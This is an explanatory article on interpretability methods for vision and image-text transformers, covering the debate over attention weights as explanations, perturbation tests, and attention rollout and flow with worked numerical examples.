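# Explaining vision transformers and image-text transformers beyond raw attention maps, 2020 to 2021

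## How image and image-text transformers work, and how heatmaps are tested

A transformer is a neural network that represents its input as a set of vectors, one for each piece, and exchanges information between them through an operation called attention. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation. By 2020 it was the standard model in language processing, and researchers had begun to use it on images in place of convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters. Attention produces a table of weights between the pieces of the input, and a row of that table is easy to draw over a picture as a heatmap. Many people took these heatmaps to be explanations of the network's answer. *Attention Is All You Need* had itself suggested that attention could also make models more interpretable.

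Doubts about this reading had built up since 2019 and led to several replacements. Attention rollout and attention flow, both from May 2020, follow the attention weights through every layer of the network. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) combined attention with gradients and a relevance score passed backwards from the output. In March 2021 the same three researchers extended the approach to models that process images and text together. All these methods work on the internal parts of a transformer.

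### From pixels to tokens

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced the vision transformer (ViT) in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* and kept it as close as they could to the language model. Their smallest version, ViT-Base, has 12 layers and 86 million parameters. It cuts a 224×224-pixel image into 16×16-pixel patches, giving a 14×14 grid of 196 patches. In general, an image of height H and width W, cut into square patches of side P, gives N = HW/P² patches.

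Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. A learned linear map turns them into a vector of 768 numbers, and the network adds a learned position vector because attention by itself does not account for where a patch was in the image. The result is a token, a unit of input that has its own vector at every layer. In a language model, a token is a word or part of a word.

The network then adds one more token at the front, the CLS token (short for "classification"). This token doesn't represent any part of the image and starts from the same learned vector every time. All 197 tokens pass through the 12 layers, and the classifier then receives only the CLS token's final vector. Information from the patches can therefore affect the answer only if it reaches the CLS token within those layers.

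The grid also sets the resolution of any heatmap built on tokens. Dosovitskiy and colleagues usually fine-tuned on images of 384 by 384 pixels, where the same patch size gives 576 patches and therefore a finer heatmap.

### Inside a layer

Tokens exchange information in the attention step. Three learned matrices turn each token's vector into three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The query of one token, multiplied with the key of another, gives a number that measures how well the two match. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the attention weights are

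A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

and the output of the step is the product AV. The softmax function turns each row of scores into positive numbers that add up to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The symbol d stands for the length of a query or key, which is 64 in ViT-Base. Vaswani and colleagues divided by its square root because the product of two long vectors tends to be large, and large scores push the softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish and training stalls.

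Row i of A therefore holds the weights that token i gives to the value vectors of all tokens, including its own. If the CLS token gives a weight of 0.3 to a patch on a dog's ear, that patch's value vector gets 30 percent of the total weight in the CLS token's update. The patch's effect on the result also depends on the contents of its value vector, which A does not record.

A layer runs several such computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. ViT-Base has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, so one forward pass produces 144 attention matrices, each of 197 by 197 entries. In each layer, the network joins the heads' 12 outputs of 64 numbers into one vector of 768 and multiplies it by another learned matrix. A single head would average everything together, but several can each draw on different positions. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far across the image each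 head collected information and found that some heads in the lowest layers already covered most of the picture, while others stayed close to their own patch.

The rest of the layer works on each token separately. A feed-forward block widens the vector from 768 to 3,072 numbers, applies a non-linear function called GELU, and narrows it again. GELU lets some negative values through, a detail that later caused trouble for older explanation methods. LayerNorm rescales a token's vector to a standard range before each block. A residual connection then adds the block's input to its output. For the tokens z that enter a layer, the whole calculation runs:

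z′ = Attention(LayerNorm(z)) + z

z″ = FeedForward(LayerNorm(z′)) + z′

Adding z carries a token's earlier content forward even when attention draws entirely on other tokens. An explanation based only on A omits this path.

Models that answer questions about pictures use the same components. Their tokens are word pieces for the text and patches or detected regions for the image. Some models put all of these into one sequence and apply self-attention, in which queries, keys and values come from the same tokens. Others take the queries from one set of tokens and the keys and values from another. Karim and Wildes (2023) call this cross-attention in *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation*. Between text and image it is also called co-attention, and the rows of A then belong to one modality and its columns to the other.

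### From a row of weights to a heatmap

A raw attention map starts with the CLS token's row of A, usually from the last layer and averaged over the heads. Dropping the weight that the CLS token gives to itself leaves 196 numbers. These go back into their 14 by 14 grid, which is enlarged to the size of the image by interpolation. Chefer and colleagues used the same last steps for their own method, so the differences between the competing maps come almost entirely from the 196 numbers.

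A set of such numbers is an attribution if each is meant to measure how much one token or pixel contributed to a particular prediction. Attribution methods existed well before vision transformers, and most start from a gradient. The gradient of a class score with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the score changes when the pixel changes slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed this gradient for every pixel in one backward pass and drew its magnitude as a map. They reasoned that a network is approximately linear near a given image, and that in a linear model the size of a weight shows how important its input is.

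Gradient × Input multiplies each gradient by the value of its input. For a score S = 2a − b, with a = 3 and b = 4, the gradients are 2 and −1, so Gradient × Input gives 6 and −4, which add up to the score of 2. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes the product as a first-order estimate of what happens to the output if the input goes to zero. The estimate is exact in a linear model but can be badly wrong in a deep network. In the paper's example, two inputs of −1 lower an output from 0.5 to 0.1, but an inactive unit between them and the output makes both gradients zero, so both inputs receive a score of zero. *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial on these methods, also remarks that the input acts as a filter independent of the model. Some of the map's crispness may therefore come from the photograph.

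By 2020, the usual heatmap method for convolutional networks was *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016). The last convolutional layer produces a stack of feature maps, coarse grids that each record where in the image a learned pattern occurs. For each map, Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell and averages these gradients into one weight. It then sums the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero, which leaves the regions that support the class. In the networks of the time, the resulting heatmap was often a 14 by 14 grid, as coarse as the patch grid of ViT-Base.

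Grad-CAM has to be adapted to work on a ViT. Only the CLS token in the last layer's output feeds the classifier, so the gradients of all the patch tokens there are zero. Chefer and colleagues got the best results when they treated the CLS row of the last attention layer as the feature map. Grad-CAM's low scores on transformers partly reflect this improvised adaptation.

### Plausible maps and faithful maps

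Suppose a photograph shows a dog and a cat, the network outputs "dog", and a heatmap highlights the dog. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what drove the model's output. The heatmap is plausible because it highlights the dog, but it is unfaithful if the network relied on a leash instead.

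Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by eye, because anyone who already knew how the model reached its answer would not need the explanation. They also argue that testing whether users work better with the explanation does not establish faithfulness. They imagine a text classifier whose heatmap marks random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking maps and make better decisions, even though none of the maps reflected the model's reasoning. By the same argument, comparing a heatmap with the hand-drawn outline of an object, a common test in computer vision, mainly measures plausibility.

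A faithful heatmap may look wrong because the model relies on the wrong features, and it is useful because it reveals this. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search, and Grad-CAM showed that the network relied on faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78 percent of the doctors were men and 93 percent of the nurses were women. After the researchers balanced the training set, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82 to 90 percent, which supports what the heatmaps had shown. Their direct test of faithfulness gave weaker results. They covered patches of an image one at a time, measured how much the network's score changed, and compared these changes with the heatmap, using 2,510 images. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation, an older gradient method, on a scale where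 1 means full agreement.

A class-specific method produces different heatmaps for "dog" and "cat" in the same photograph, while a class-agnostic method produces the same map for both. When Selvaraju and colleagues compared two methods on a photograph of a dog and a cat, Guided Backpropagation gave nearly identical maps for the two animals, while Grad-CAM marked only the animal named by the class. Raw attention is class-agnostic because the classes enter the calculation only in the classifier, after the last attention layer, so the attention weights are the same for every class. Gradient methods start from a chosen class, but Chefer and colleagues observed that many of them return much the same map for every class in practice.

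### Perturbation tests

If a heatmap is faithful, removing high-scoring parts should harm the prediction and removing low-scoring parts should not. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) turned this into a measurement with two orders of removal, most relevant first and least relevant first. Chefer and colleagues applied both to the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They masked a growing share of the pixels, from 10 to 90 percent, and recorded how often the network's top prediction was still correct.

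The positive test masks the highest-scoring pixels first. Accuracy should fall sharply early on, so a smaller area under the accuracy curve is better. The negative test masks the lowest-scoring pixels first. Accuracy should stay high for as long as possible, so a larger area is better.

In this invented example, two heatmap methods, A and B, explain the same network. The figures are accuracies in percent. The area is divided by the width of the range to give an average accuracy.

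| Pixels masked | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive test, method A | 60 | 30 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 21.5 |
| Positive test, method B | 70 | 50 | 34 | 20 | 10 | 36.0 |
| Negative test, method A | 80 | 74 | 62 | 40 | 12 | 55.5 |
| Negative test, method B | 76 | 62 | 44 | 26 | 8 | 43.5 |

Method A does better on both tests. The gap between its two areas is 34 points, compared with 7.5 for method B. A method that scored pixels at random would have a gap of about zero, because both removal orders would be random. The areas depend on the network and the masking method, so figures from different experiments cannot be compared directly.

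Chefer and colleagues ran each test twice, once with the map for the class that the network predicted and once with the map for the true class. Using the true class should improve a class-specific method's score, while a class-agnostic method scores the same both times because it produces the same map for either class.

These tests need no human judge, but a photograph with half its pixels masked is unlike anything the network saw in training, and accuracy may fall for that reason alone. *RISE* (2018) proposed two related measures: deletion, which resembles the positive test, and insertion, which starts from an empty image and adds the highest-scoring pixels first. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) favours deletion because its early steps stay close to a real image, and reports that insertion gives higher scores to maps that are more spread out. The negative test ends with only the top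 tenth of the pixels in view, as in the early steps of insertion, so its last steps probably deserve less weight than its first.

Every heatmap also assumes that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg state but do not endorse. It fails for a photograph of two dogs. Masking either dog may leave the model's answer unchanged because the other is enough, so a test that removes one region at a time would indicate that neither matters.

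## Why attention weights were doubted as explanations, 2019 to 2020

The dispute over attention began in language processing, mostly with recurrent networks, an older type of model that processes a text one word at a time and carries a running state from each word to the next. The usual variant in 2019 was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which has gates that control what the state keeps. One LSTM running forwards and another running backwards together give each word a hidden vector that can depend on the whole text. A single attention layer then uses softmax to give each hidden vector a weight, adds up the weighted vectors and passes the sum to a classifier. Researchers often coloured the words of a text by these weights to explain the network's answer.

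### Weak correlation and interchangeable weights

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should produce a different prediction. They tested both conditions on ten datasets covering text classification, question answering and natural language inference.

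For the first condition, they compared attention with the gradient of the output with respect to each word, holding the attention weights fixed, and with leave-one-out, the change in the output after deleting a single word. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On IMDB film reviews, the mean τ between attention and gradients was 0.37, so the rankings agreed on a little over two thirds of the pairs, compared with half by chance. Across all the datasets, the mean ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for LSTMs and from 0.48 to 0.84 for a much simpler encoder that transforms each word's vector separately.

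Jain and Wallace hypothesized a cause for this contrast. In an LSTM, the hidden vector at the position of the word "waste" may contain information from any other word, so a large weight on that vector need not be a large weight on "waste".

For the second condition, they shuffled the weights of each text 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. For many texts the change was small, even where the original weights were concentrated on a few words. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by at most 0.01 in classification, or 0.05 in question answering. They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which cannot exceed 0.69, and for many texts the search came close to that limit. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the constructed weights highlighted "was".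 The network scored the review 0.01, which is strongly negative, with either set of weights.

One exception was recognising diabetes from hospital notes, where a few words indicated the disease almost by themselves. Moving attention weight away from those words changed the positive predictions.

Jain and Wallace did not treat gradients or leave-one-out as the correct answer. They also acknowledged that irrelevant words in a long text add noise to τ. But the same noise should have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, which was on average more than 0.2 higher than the agreement between attention and leave-one-out. Another limitation is that a network's attention layer might never produce the constructed weights.

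### Setting weights to zero

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested only whether attention correctly ranks the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, not how those vectors relate to the original words. They set some weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to one, and ran the classifier again. Without the rescaling, the weighted sum of the vectors would have shrunk towards zero, which never happened in training.

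Their networks sorted reviews and questions into five or ten classes. One design computed attention over the sentences of a document, usually ten or fewer. In the version with a recurrent encoder, they removed either the highest-weighted sentence or a random one. For 84 to 90 percent of documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the predicted class. Redundancy probably explains part of this, as in the photograph of two dogs, since several sentences may each be enough to identify the topic.

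Serrano and Smith removed vectors one after another, starting with the highest attention weight, until the predicted class changed. The better the ranking, the fewer removals this should take. They compared the attention ranking with a random order, a ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight, and a ranking by the product of gradient and weight. Attention often did better than the random order but clearly worse than the gradient. In each of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient ranking changed the decision with fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did. The product often needed slightly fewer removals than the gradient alone. Chefer, Gur and Wolf used the same product in their method of March 2021.

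The result again depended on the encoder. Decisions changed sooner in convolutional networks, where a word's vector draws only on its neighbours. They changed much sooner in networks without an encoder, where ranking by attention worked about as well as ranking by gradient, or better. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) repeated the removal test and again found that an ordinary LSTM needed many removals before its decision changed, while two modified LSTMs needed far fewer. In question answering, even the ordinary LSTM's decision changed quickly, because it could not give the answer once the vectors of the answer words were gone. The reliability of attention weights therefore varies with the task as well as the network.

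### The reply by Wiegreffe and Pinter

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the experiments with altered weights. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each text without changing the parameters that compute them, so they had not shown that any trained network would produce such weights. A second possible explanation also does not make the first one false. A classifier with two classes reduces a text to a single number, and there are many ways to get the same number from an average film review of 179 words.

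Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and ran them on LSTMs with two-class tasks. The first replaced the learned weights with equal weights for every word. On two news datasets, this barely lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. It fell from 0.964 to 0.960 on one and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other. They concluded that these datasets could not settle whether attention weights explain predictions, because the networks hardly needed attention there.

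They then trained eight networks from different random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary without deliberate changes. The weights stayed similar on short film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). They varied widely on the records of patients without diabetes, which makes the altered weights for those records less surprising.

The remaining two tests belong together. The researchers trained an adversary, a complete network rewarded for matching the original predictions while keeping its attention weights far from the original ones. They also built a simple network that processes each word separately and gave it fixed weights from various sources. If two sets of weights are equally good explanations, they reasoned, both should be equally useful to the simple network. These are its F1 scores:

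| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights helped the simple network more than the weights it learned itself. The adversary's weights did worse than equal weights on both sets of film reviews, but matched the original weights on anemia records. The LSTM's weights therefore contain information about which words matter for the task. But the test measures how useful the weights are to a different network, so it cannot establish whether they are faithful, meaning that the LSTM's own answer depended on the highlighted words.

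The adversary's results also support part of the original criticism. On IMDB it reached an F1 score of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original network, with an average divergence of 0.405 between their attention weights. A network can therefore learn to classify equally well with quite different attention, though Wiegreffe and Pinter found that the per-text method had made this seem easier than it is. They accepted that the result should worry anyone who wants a single faithful explanation from attention, but held that attention could still provide plausible ones.

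Later surveys also took this middle position. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) advises extreme care in drawing conclusions from attention patterns, but acknowledges that they can reveal when a model focuses on the wrong part of its input. *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021) reports evidence that attention weights were essential to explaining models with two input sequences. Models that combine a question with an image also have two inputs, so attention weights may explain them better than they explain text classifiers.

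### What carries over to transformers

The negative results of 2019 come mainly from networks with a recurrent encoder and one attention layer directly before the classifier. A vision transformer has no recurrent encoder and uses attention in every layer, so the correlations and removal counts do not transfer to it. Serrano and Smith noted that self-attention and multiple heads might behave differently.

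The result with equal weights probably does not transfer to vision transformers either. An LSTM has already spread information through the text before its attention layer, so equal weights may lose little. In a vision transformer, only attention can spread information between image patches.

The explanation for the weak correlations also applies to transformers, because their vectors mix information from many inputs. In a transformer, however, attention does the mixing, so the attention matrices of earlier layers contain a partial record of it that is not available for a recurrent encoder.

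### Late tokens are mixtures

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured this mixing in BERT, a language transformer that has 12 layers of 12 heads, like ViT-Base. For each hidden vector, they computed the gradient with respect to every input token, then divided the length of each gradient by the total to get shares that add up to one. The median share of a token's own input in its vector was 30.6 percent after the first layer, 14.4 percent after the sixth and 10.7 percent after the last. In the last two layers, some other input had the largest share in 30 percent of the vectors.

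A last-layer attention map still draws each weight at the token's original position. If the figures for BERT roughly hold for vision models, a bright patch in such a map contributes only a small part of the vector that receives the weight.

However, the original token does not disappear. The sequences in this experiment averaged 58 tokens, so equal mixing would give each input a share of under 2 percent. Brunner and colleagues also trained a linear map to identify the input token from its last-layer vector, choosing among the tokens of the same sequence. It was correct for 93 percent of tokens. A token can apparently remain recognisable while most of the measured influence comes from other tokens. The measured shares also depend on the method, because a gradient ignores the size of the input.

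### Different weights, same output

The same paper proves that attention weights often cannot be worked out from a head's output. Suppose a head combines three tokens whose value vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). The weights 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 give the output (0.5, 0.5), and so do 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. A heatmap would show the third token as the least important with the first set of weights and by far the most important with the second.

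An attention head's output for one token is aT, where a is the token's row of attention weights and the rows of T are the value vectors of all tokens, multiplied by the head's output matrix. At most d rows of T are linearly independent, where d is the length of a value vector. If the number of tokens, n, is greater than d, a can change in at least n − d independent directions without changing aT. Requiring the weights to sum to one removes at most one of these directions. Softmax weights are all positive, so they remain positive if the change is small enough. For a head of ViT-Base, with 197 tokens and value vectors of length 64, at least 132 such directions remain.

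Brunner and colleagues proposed effective attention as a correction. It subtracts from the weights the component that has no influence on the output:

effective a = a − (projection of a onto the directions x for which xT = 0)

In the example with three tokens, both sets of weights have the same effective attention, one third for each token. Effective weights can also be negative and need not add up to one. In BERT, whose value vectors also have length 64, effective and raw attention are identical for sequences of up to 64 tokens and then differ more as the sequence grows. The raw weights in the middle layers have a large peak on the separator token, a marker between two passages of text, but this peak disappears in effective attention.

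Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to altered weights also applies to the proof, because a network's queries and keys produce one particular set of weights, even if others would have given the same output. Effective attention is less exposed to this objection because it takes the weights the network did produce and removes the part that has no effect.

### Large weights on small vectors

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, made a simpler correction. The output of a head for token i is

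yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

where αᵢⱼ is the attention weight and f(xⱼ) is the value vector of token j multiplied by the head's output matrix. Each term has two factors, and a raw attention map shows only α. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the length of the whole term, ‖αf(x)‖.

If two tokens have attention weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and their transformed value vectors have lengths of 0.1 and 2, their contributions have lengths of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. The heatmap shows the first token as four times as important as the second, although the second adds a vector five times as long.

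Real differences are usually smaller. In BERT the lengths typically ranged from 0.78 to 1.22 times the average for a head, but in the head with the widest spread they ran from 0.96 to 12.66. For the separator token, weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the largest weights tended to fall on the shortest vectors, which kept the contributions small. For ordinary tokens the correlation was only −0.06. Kobayashi and colleagues interpret a large weight on the separator as a way for a head to add almost nothing, since softmax forces it to place its weight somewhere. This agrees with the missing peak in effective attention.

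They also used a translation model to test whether lengths identify matching words in German and English better than weights do. Using lengths instead of weights lowered the error rate against hand-made word alignments from 29.8 to 25.0 in the best layer. Because this test measures agreement with human judgement, the result is evidence of plausibility more than faithfulness.

Vector length is also a limited measure, because it doesn't show when two long vectors point in opposite directions and cancel each other. The analysis covers one attention layer at a time, so it does not trace a token in a late layer back to the input.

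A recent experiment on language models gives another reason to distinguish attention weights from their effect on the output. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) compared what happened when a model obeyed an instruction not to use a certain word with what happened when it used the word anyway. The average attention to the word in the instruction was 0.012 when the model obeyed and 0.011 when it failed. The paper describes attention weights as a routing signal that does not directly indicate which information the model uses.

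### Heads that matter and heads that do not

Averaging the heads of a layer into one map treats them as equally important. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) tested this assumption in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, using translation models with 48 heads in the encoder, the part that processes the source sentence.

Voita and colleagues ranked the heads with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes an output score backwards through the network. At each step, LRP divides a unit's relevance among the units below in proportion to their contributions. If a unit with relevance 8 is the sum of inputs 3 and 1, those inputs receive 6 and 2. The total must stay the same, a requirement known as conservation. Voita and colleagues started from the score of the model's most likely next word and added up the relevance that reached each head. They only wanted to compare heads, so they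 stopped there and produced no map of the input. Their rules also skipped the non-linear activation functions.

In every layer, a few heads received far more relevance than the others. Many of them had a recognisable function, such as attending mostly to the neighbouring word or linking a verb to its subject. Heads with higher relevance generally concentrated their weights more sharply, with one clear exception. The most relevant head in the first layer spread its attention fairly widely and favoured the rarest words in the sentence, so judging heads by their largest weights would have missed it.

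The researchers then removed heads by a method that did not use LRP, multiplying each head's output by a learned gate and penalising every gate that stayed open. In an English-Russian model, removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered the BLEU score, a measure of overlap with reference translations, by only 0.15, from about 29.6. Heads with recognisable functions were removed last, which supports the LRP ranking. However, the encoder continued to train during the removal, and some functions moved to the remaining heads, so the removed heads may have influenced the original model's translations.

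### Sign, class and feed-forward blocks

A transformer's softmax attention weights are never negative, so they cannot distinguish evidence for an answer from evidence against it. For example, a patch showing a cat may receive a large weight but lower the score for "dog". Later tests on visual question answering measured how often attention-based maps confuse the two kinds of evidence. Effective attention can have negative values, but these do not solve the problem because they relate to a head's output and have no fixed relation to a class's score.

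Raw attention is also class-agnostic. Serrano and Smith recognised that this complicates their test, since a vector with a large weight might matter for a class other than the one the network chose. Measuring importance only by changes in the chosen class would miss that effect.

Finally, attention weights leave out the feed-forward blocks, which hold about two thirds of each layer's parameters in ViT-Base. A layer's two feed-forward matrices contain about 4.7 million parameters, and its four attention matrices contain about 2.4 million.

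Raw attention has six distinct faults, and a new method may repair some of them and leave the rest:

| Fault | What a repair requires |
|---|---|
| Mixing across layers | Trace importance through all layers, including the residual connections, back to the input |
| Ignored values | Account for the length and direction of the value vectors |
| Ignored heads | Weight each head by its influence on the prediction |
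| No sign | Separate evidence for an answer from evidence against it |
| No class | Start from the score of a chosen class |
| Ignored feed-forward blocks | Include the changes these blocks make to each token |

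## Attention rollout and attention flow, May 2020

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two methods to address the first of these faults, the mixing of tokens across layers. Both need only the attention weights from one forward pass, without gradients or retraining. They treat the transformer as a graph in which every token has a node at every layer, and an edge with an attention weight connects each node to every node in the layer below. The methods differ in how they trace the CLS token's top-layer node back to the input tokens.

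### Adding the residual connection

The attention weights alone leave out the residual connection, so Abnar and Zuidema first add it. They write the update of one layer as

V + WV = (W + I)V

where the rows of V are the token vectors, W is the layer's attention matrix averaged over its heads, and I is the identity matrix, which passes every token on unchanged. Each row of W adds up to one, so each row of W + I adds up to two. Halving it restores the total:

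A = 0.5W + 0.5I

This formula attributes half of every token's new vector to its own previous vector, in every layer and for every input. This fixed share doesn't account for the value and output matrices, which a real layer applies before adding the vectors, or for the attention output's length, which may be much longer or shorter than that of the vector it is added to. The formula also omits LayerNorm and the feed-forward block, and gives every head equal weight. Abnar and Zuidema acknowledge that they make many simplifying assumptions and advise caution in interpreting the results.

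### Rollout: adding up the paths

Attention rollout treats each entry of A as the proportion of information that passes along an edge. The weight of a path through several layers is the product of its edges, and a token's score is the sum over all paths that lead to it. Matrix multiplication computes exactly this sum:

R = A_L A_(L−1) … A_1

Here A_1 belongs to the lowest layer and A_L to the highest. The CLS row of R gives the heatmap. In ViT-Base, about 10²⁵ paths lead from the final CLS token to any one patch, and rollout sums their weights with 11 matrix multiplications.

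A network with two layers and three tokens (CLS, p1 and p2) is small enough to calculate by hand. Each row lists the weights given to the three tokens, in that order.

| Row | W | A = 0.5W + 0.5I |
|---|---|---|
| Lower layer, CLS | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
| Lower layer, p1 | 0, 0.2, 0.8 | 0, 0.6, 0.4 |
| Lower layer, p2 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Upper layer, CLS | 0, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

Raw attention in the upper layer gives p1 a score of 1 and p2 a score of 0. But in the lower layer, p1 gave 80 percent of its attention to p2, so its vector already contains information from p2. Rollout takes this into account:

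0.5 × (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) + 0.5 × (0, 0.6, 0.4) = (0.3, 0.4, 0.3)

The score of 0.3 for p2 comes from two paths, 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 through the CLS token and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 through p1. Rollout scores always add up to one because each row of every A does.

### Flow: treating weights as capacities

Attention flow uses the same graph but treats each entry of A as the capacity of a pipe. Every node between the top and the bottom must pass on exactly as much as it receives. A token's score is the maximum flow from the CLS token at the top to that token at the bottom.

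A path can carry only as much as its lowest-capacity edge, so its weight is the minimum of its edge weights instead of their product. Because paths that share an edge must also share its capacity, their weights cannot simply be added, and computing the flow through a deep network requires a maximum-flow algorithm.

In the small example, no two paths to the same token share a pipe, so each token's total flow is the sum of the flows along its paths. The path to p2 through the CLS token carries min(0.5, 0.2) = 0.2, and the path through p1 carries min(0.5, 0.4) = 0.4, for a total of 0.6. The same calculation gives 0.7 for p1 and 0.5 for the CLS token. The scores (0.5, 0.7, 0.6) add up to 1.8 because the method calculates each token's flow separately, with the network's full capacity available each time.

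Both methods rank p1 and p2 in the same order here, but flow puts their scores closer together. Abnar and Zuidema saw the same tendency in their own maps, where flow spread its weight fairly evenly over a group of important tokens while rollout concentrated on fewer.

### Tests on text

For their main test, Abnar and Zuidema trained a small transformer with 6 layers and 8 heads to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", the verb should be singular because it agrees with "key", not "cabinets". The model was right 96 percent of the time.

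"Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers" compares the attention scores with two other measures of importance on 2,000 sentences. The first, blank-out, replaces one token at a time with a placeholder for unknown words and records how much the probability of the correct answer changes. The second is the gradient with respect to the input. The table gives the mean rank correlations for maps that start from the CLS token at each layer.

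| Compared with | Method | Layer 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank-out | Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Blank-out | Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Blank-out | Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Gradient | Raw attention | 0.53 | 0.16 | −0.06 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Gradient | Rollout | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
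| Gradient | Flow | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

At the last layer, the one people usually visualize, both methods agree with blank-out scores far better than raw attention does. Their advantage over raw attention is smaller when the comparison is with gradients, where rollout scores 0.54, flow 0.61 and raw attention 0.46. Flow reaches its best values by the third or fourth layer, while rollout improves slowly.

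However, raw attention in the first layer had a correlation of 0.69 with blank-out, almost as high as rollout at the last layer. The tokens have not yet mixed when the first layer computes its attention, so each weight still corresponds to a single word. For this network, plotting raw attention from the first layer instead of the last would have improved the result nearly as much as using rollout.

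In the first column, for layer 1, the correlation falls from 0.69 for raw attention to 0.32 for rollout and flow, even though at that layer both are just the raw weights after the residual correction. The correction raises the CLS token's own score and halves the weights of all other tokens, which leaves their order unchanged. The fall must therefore come from the CLS token moving up the ranking. An image heatmap leaves out the CLS token's score, so this loss would not affect it.

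The results for a larger model were much weaker. Abnar and Zuidema tested the methods on DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, trained to recognise the sentiment of film reviews. They compared the methods only with gradients, on 100 sentences. At the last layer, the mean correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, and none of the correlations they report for any layer exceeded 0.14. The differences between methods are small compared with the variation between sentences, which was about 0.2.

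They also examined individual sentences. In "Mary convinced John of [his or her] love", with the pronoun hidden, the pronoun BERT predicted matched the name that flow gave more weight, but not the one that rollout or last-layer raw attention did. In a similar sentence about an author and Sara, both rollout and flow matched the prediction. Two sentences are too few to establish which method is better.

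Rollout did poorly in a larger comparison on text. In *Generalized Attention Flow*, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) masked the highest-scoring 10 to 90 percent of the tokens and averaged the resulting fall in the predicted class's probability, where a larger fall is better.

| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Yelp | Amazon | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.348 | 0.329 | 0.383 | 0.353 | 0.301 |
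| Rollout | 0.322 | 0.354 | 0.260 | 0.304 | 0.249 |
| Flow | 0.371 | 0.313 | 0.398 | 0.388 | 0.352 |

Rollout did worse than raw attention on four of the five datasets, while flow did better on four. The strong results on verb number therefore do not carry over to text classification in general.

Abnar and Zuidema, whose paper came out five months before the vision transformer, did not test any image models. They analysed only encoders, in which every token can attend to every other. In a decoder, which generates text from left to right, earlier tokens cannot attend to later ones, so both methods favour the beginning of the sequence unless the user corrects for this.

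### Cost

Abnar and Zuidema give the computational complexity of rollout as O(d·n²) and that of flow as its square, O(d²·n⁴), where d is here the number of layers and n the number of tokens. For ViT-Base, with 12 layers and 197 tokens, these expressions equal about 466,000 and 217 billion. At a resolution of 384 by 384 pixels, which gives 577 tokens, they rise to about 4 million and 16 trillion.

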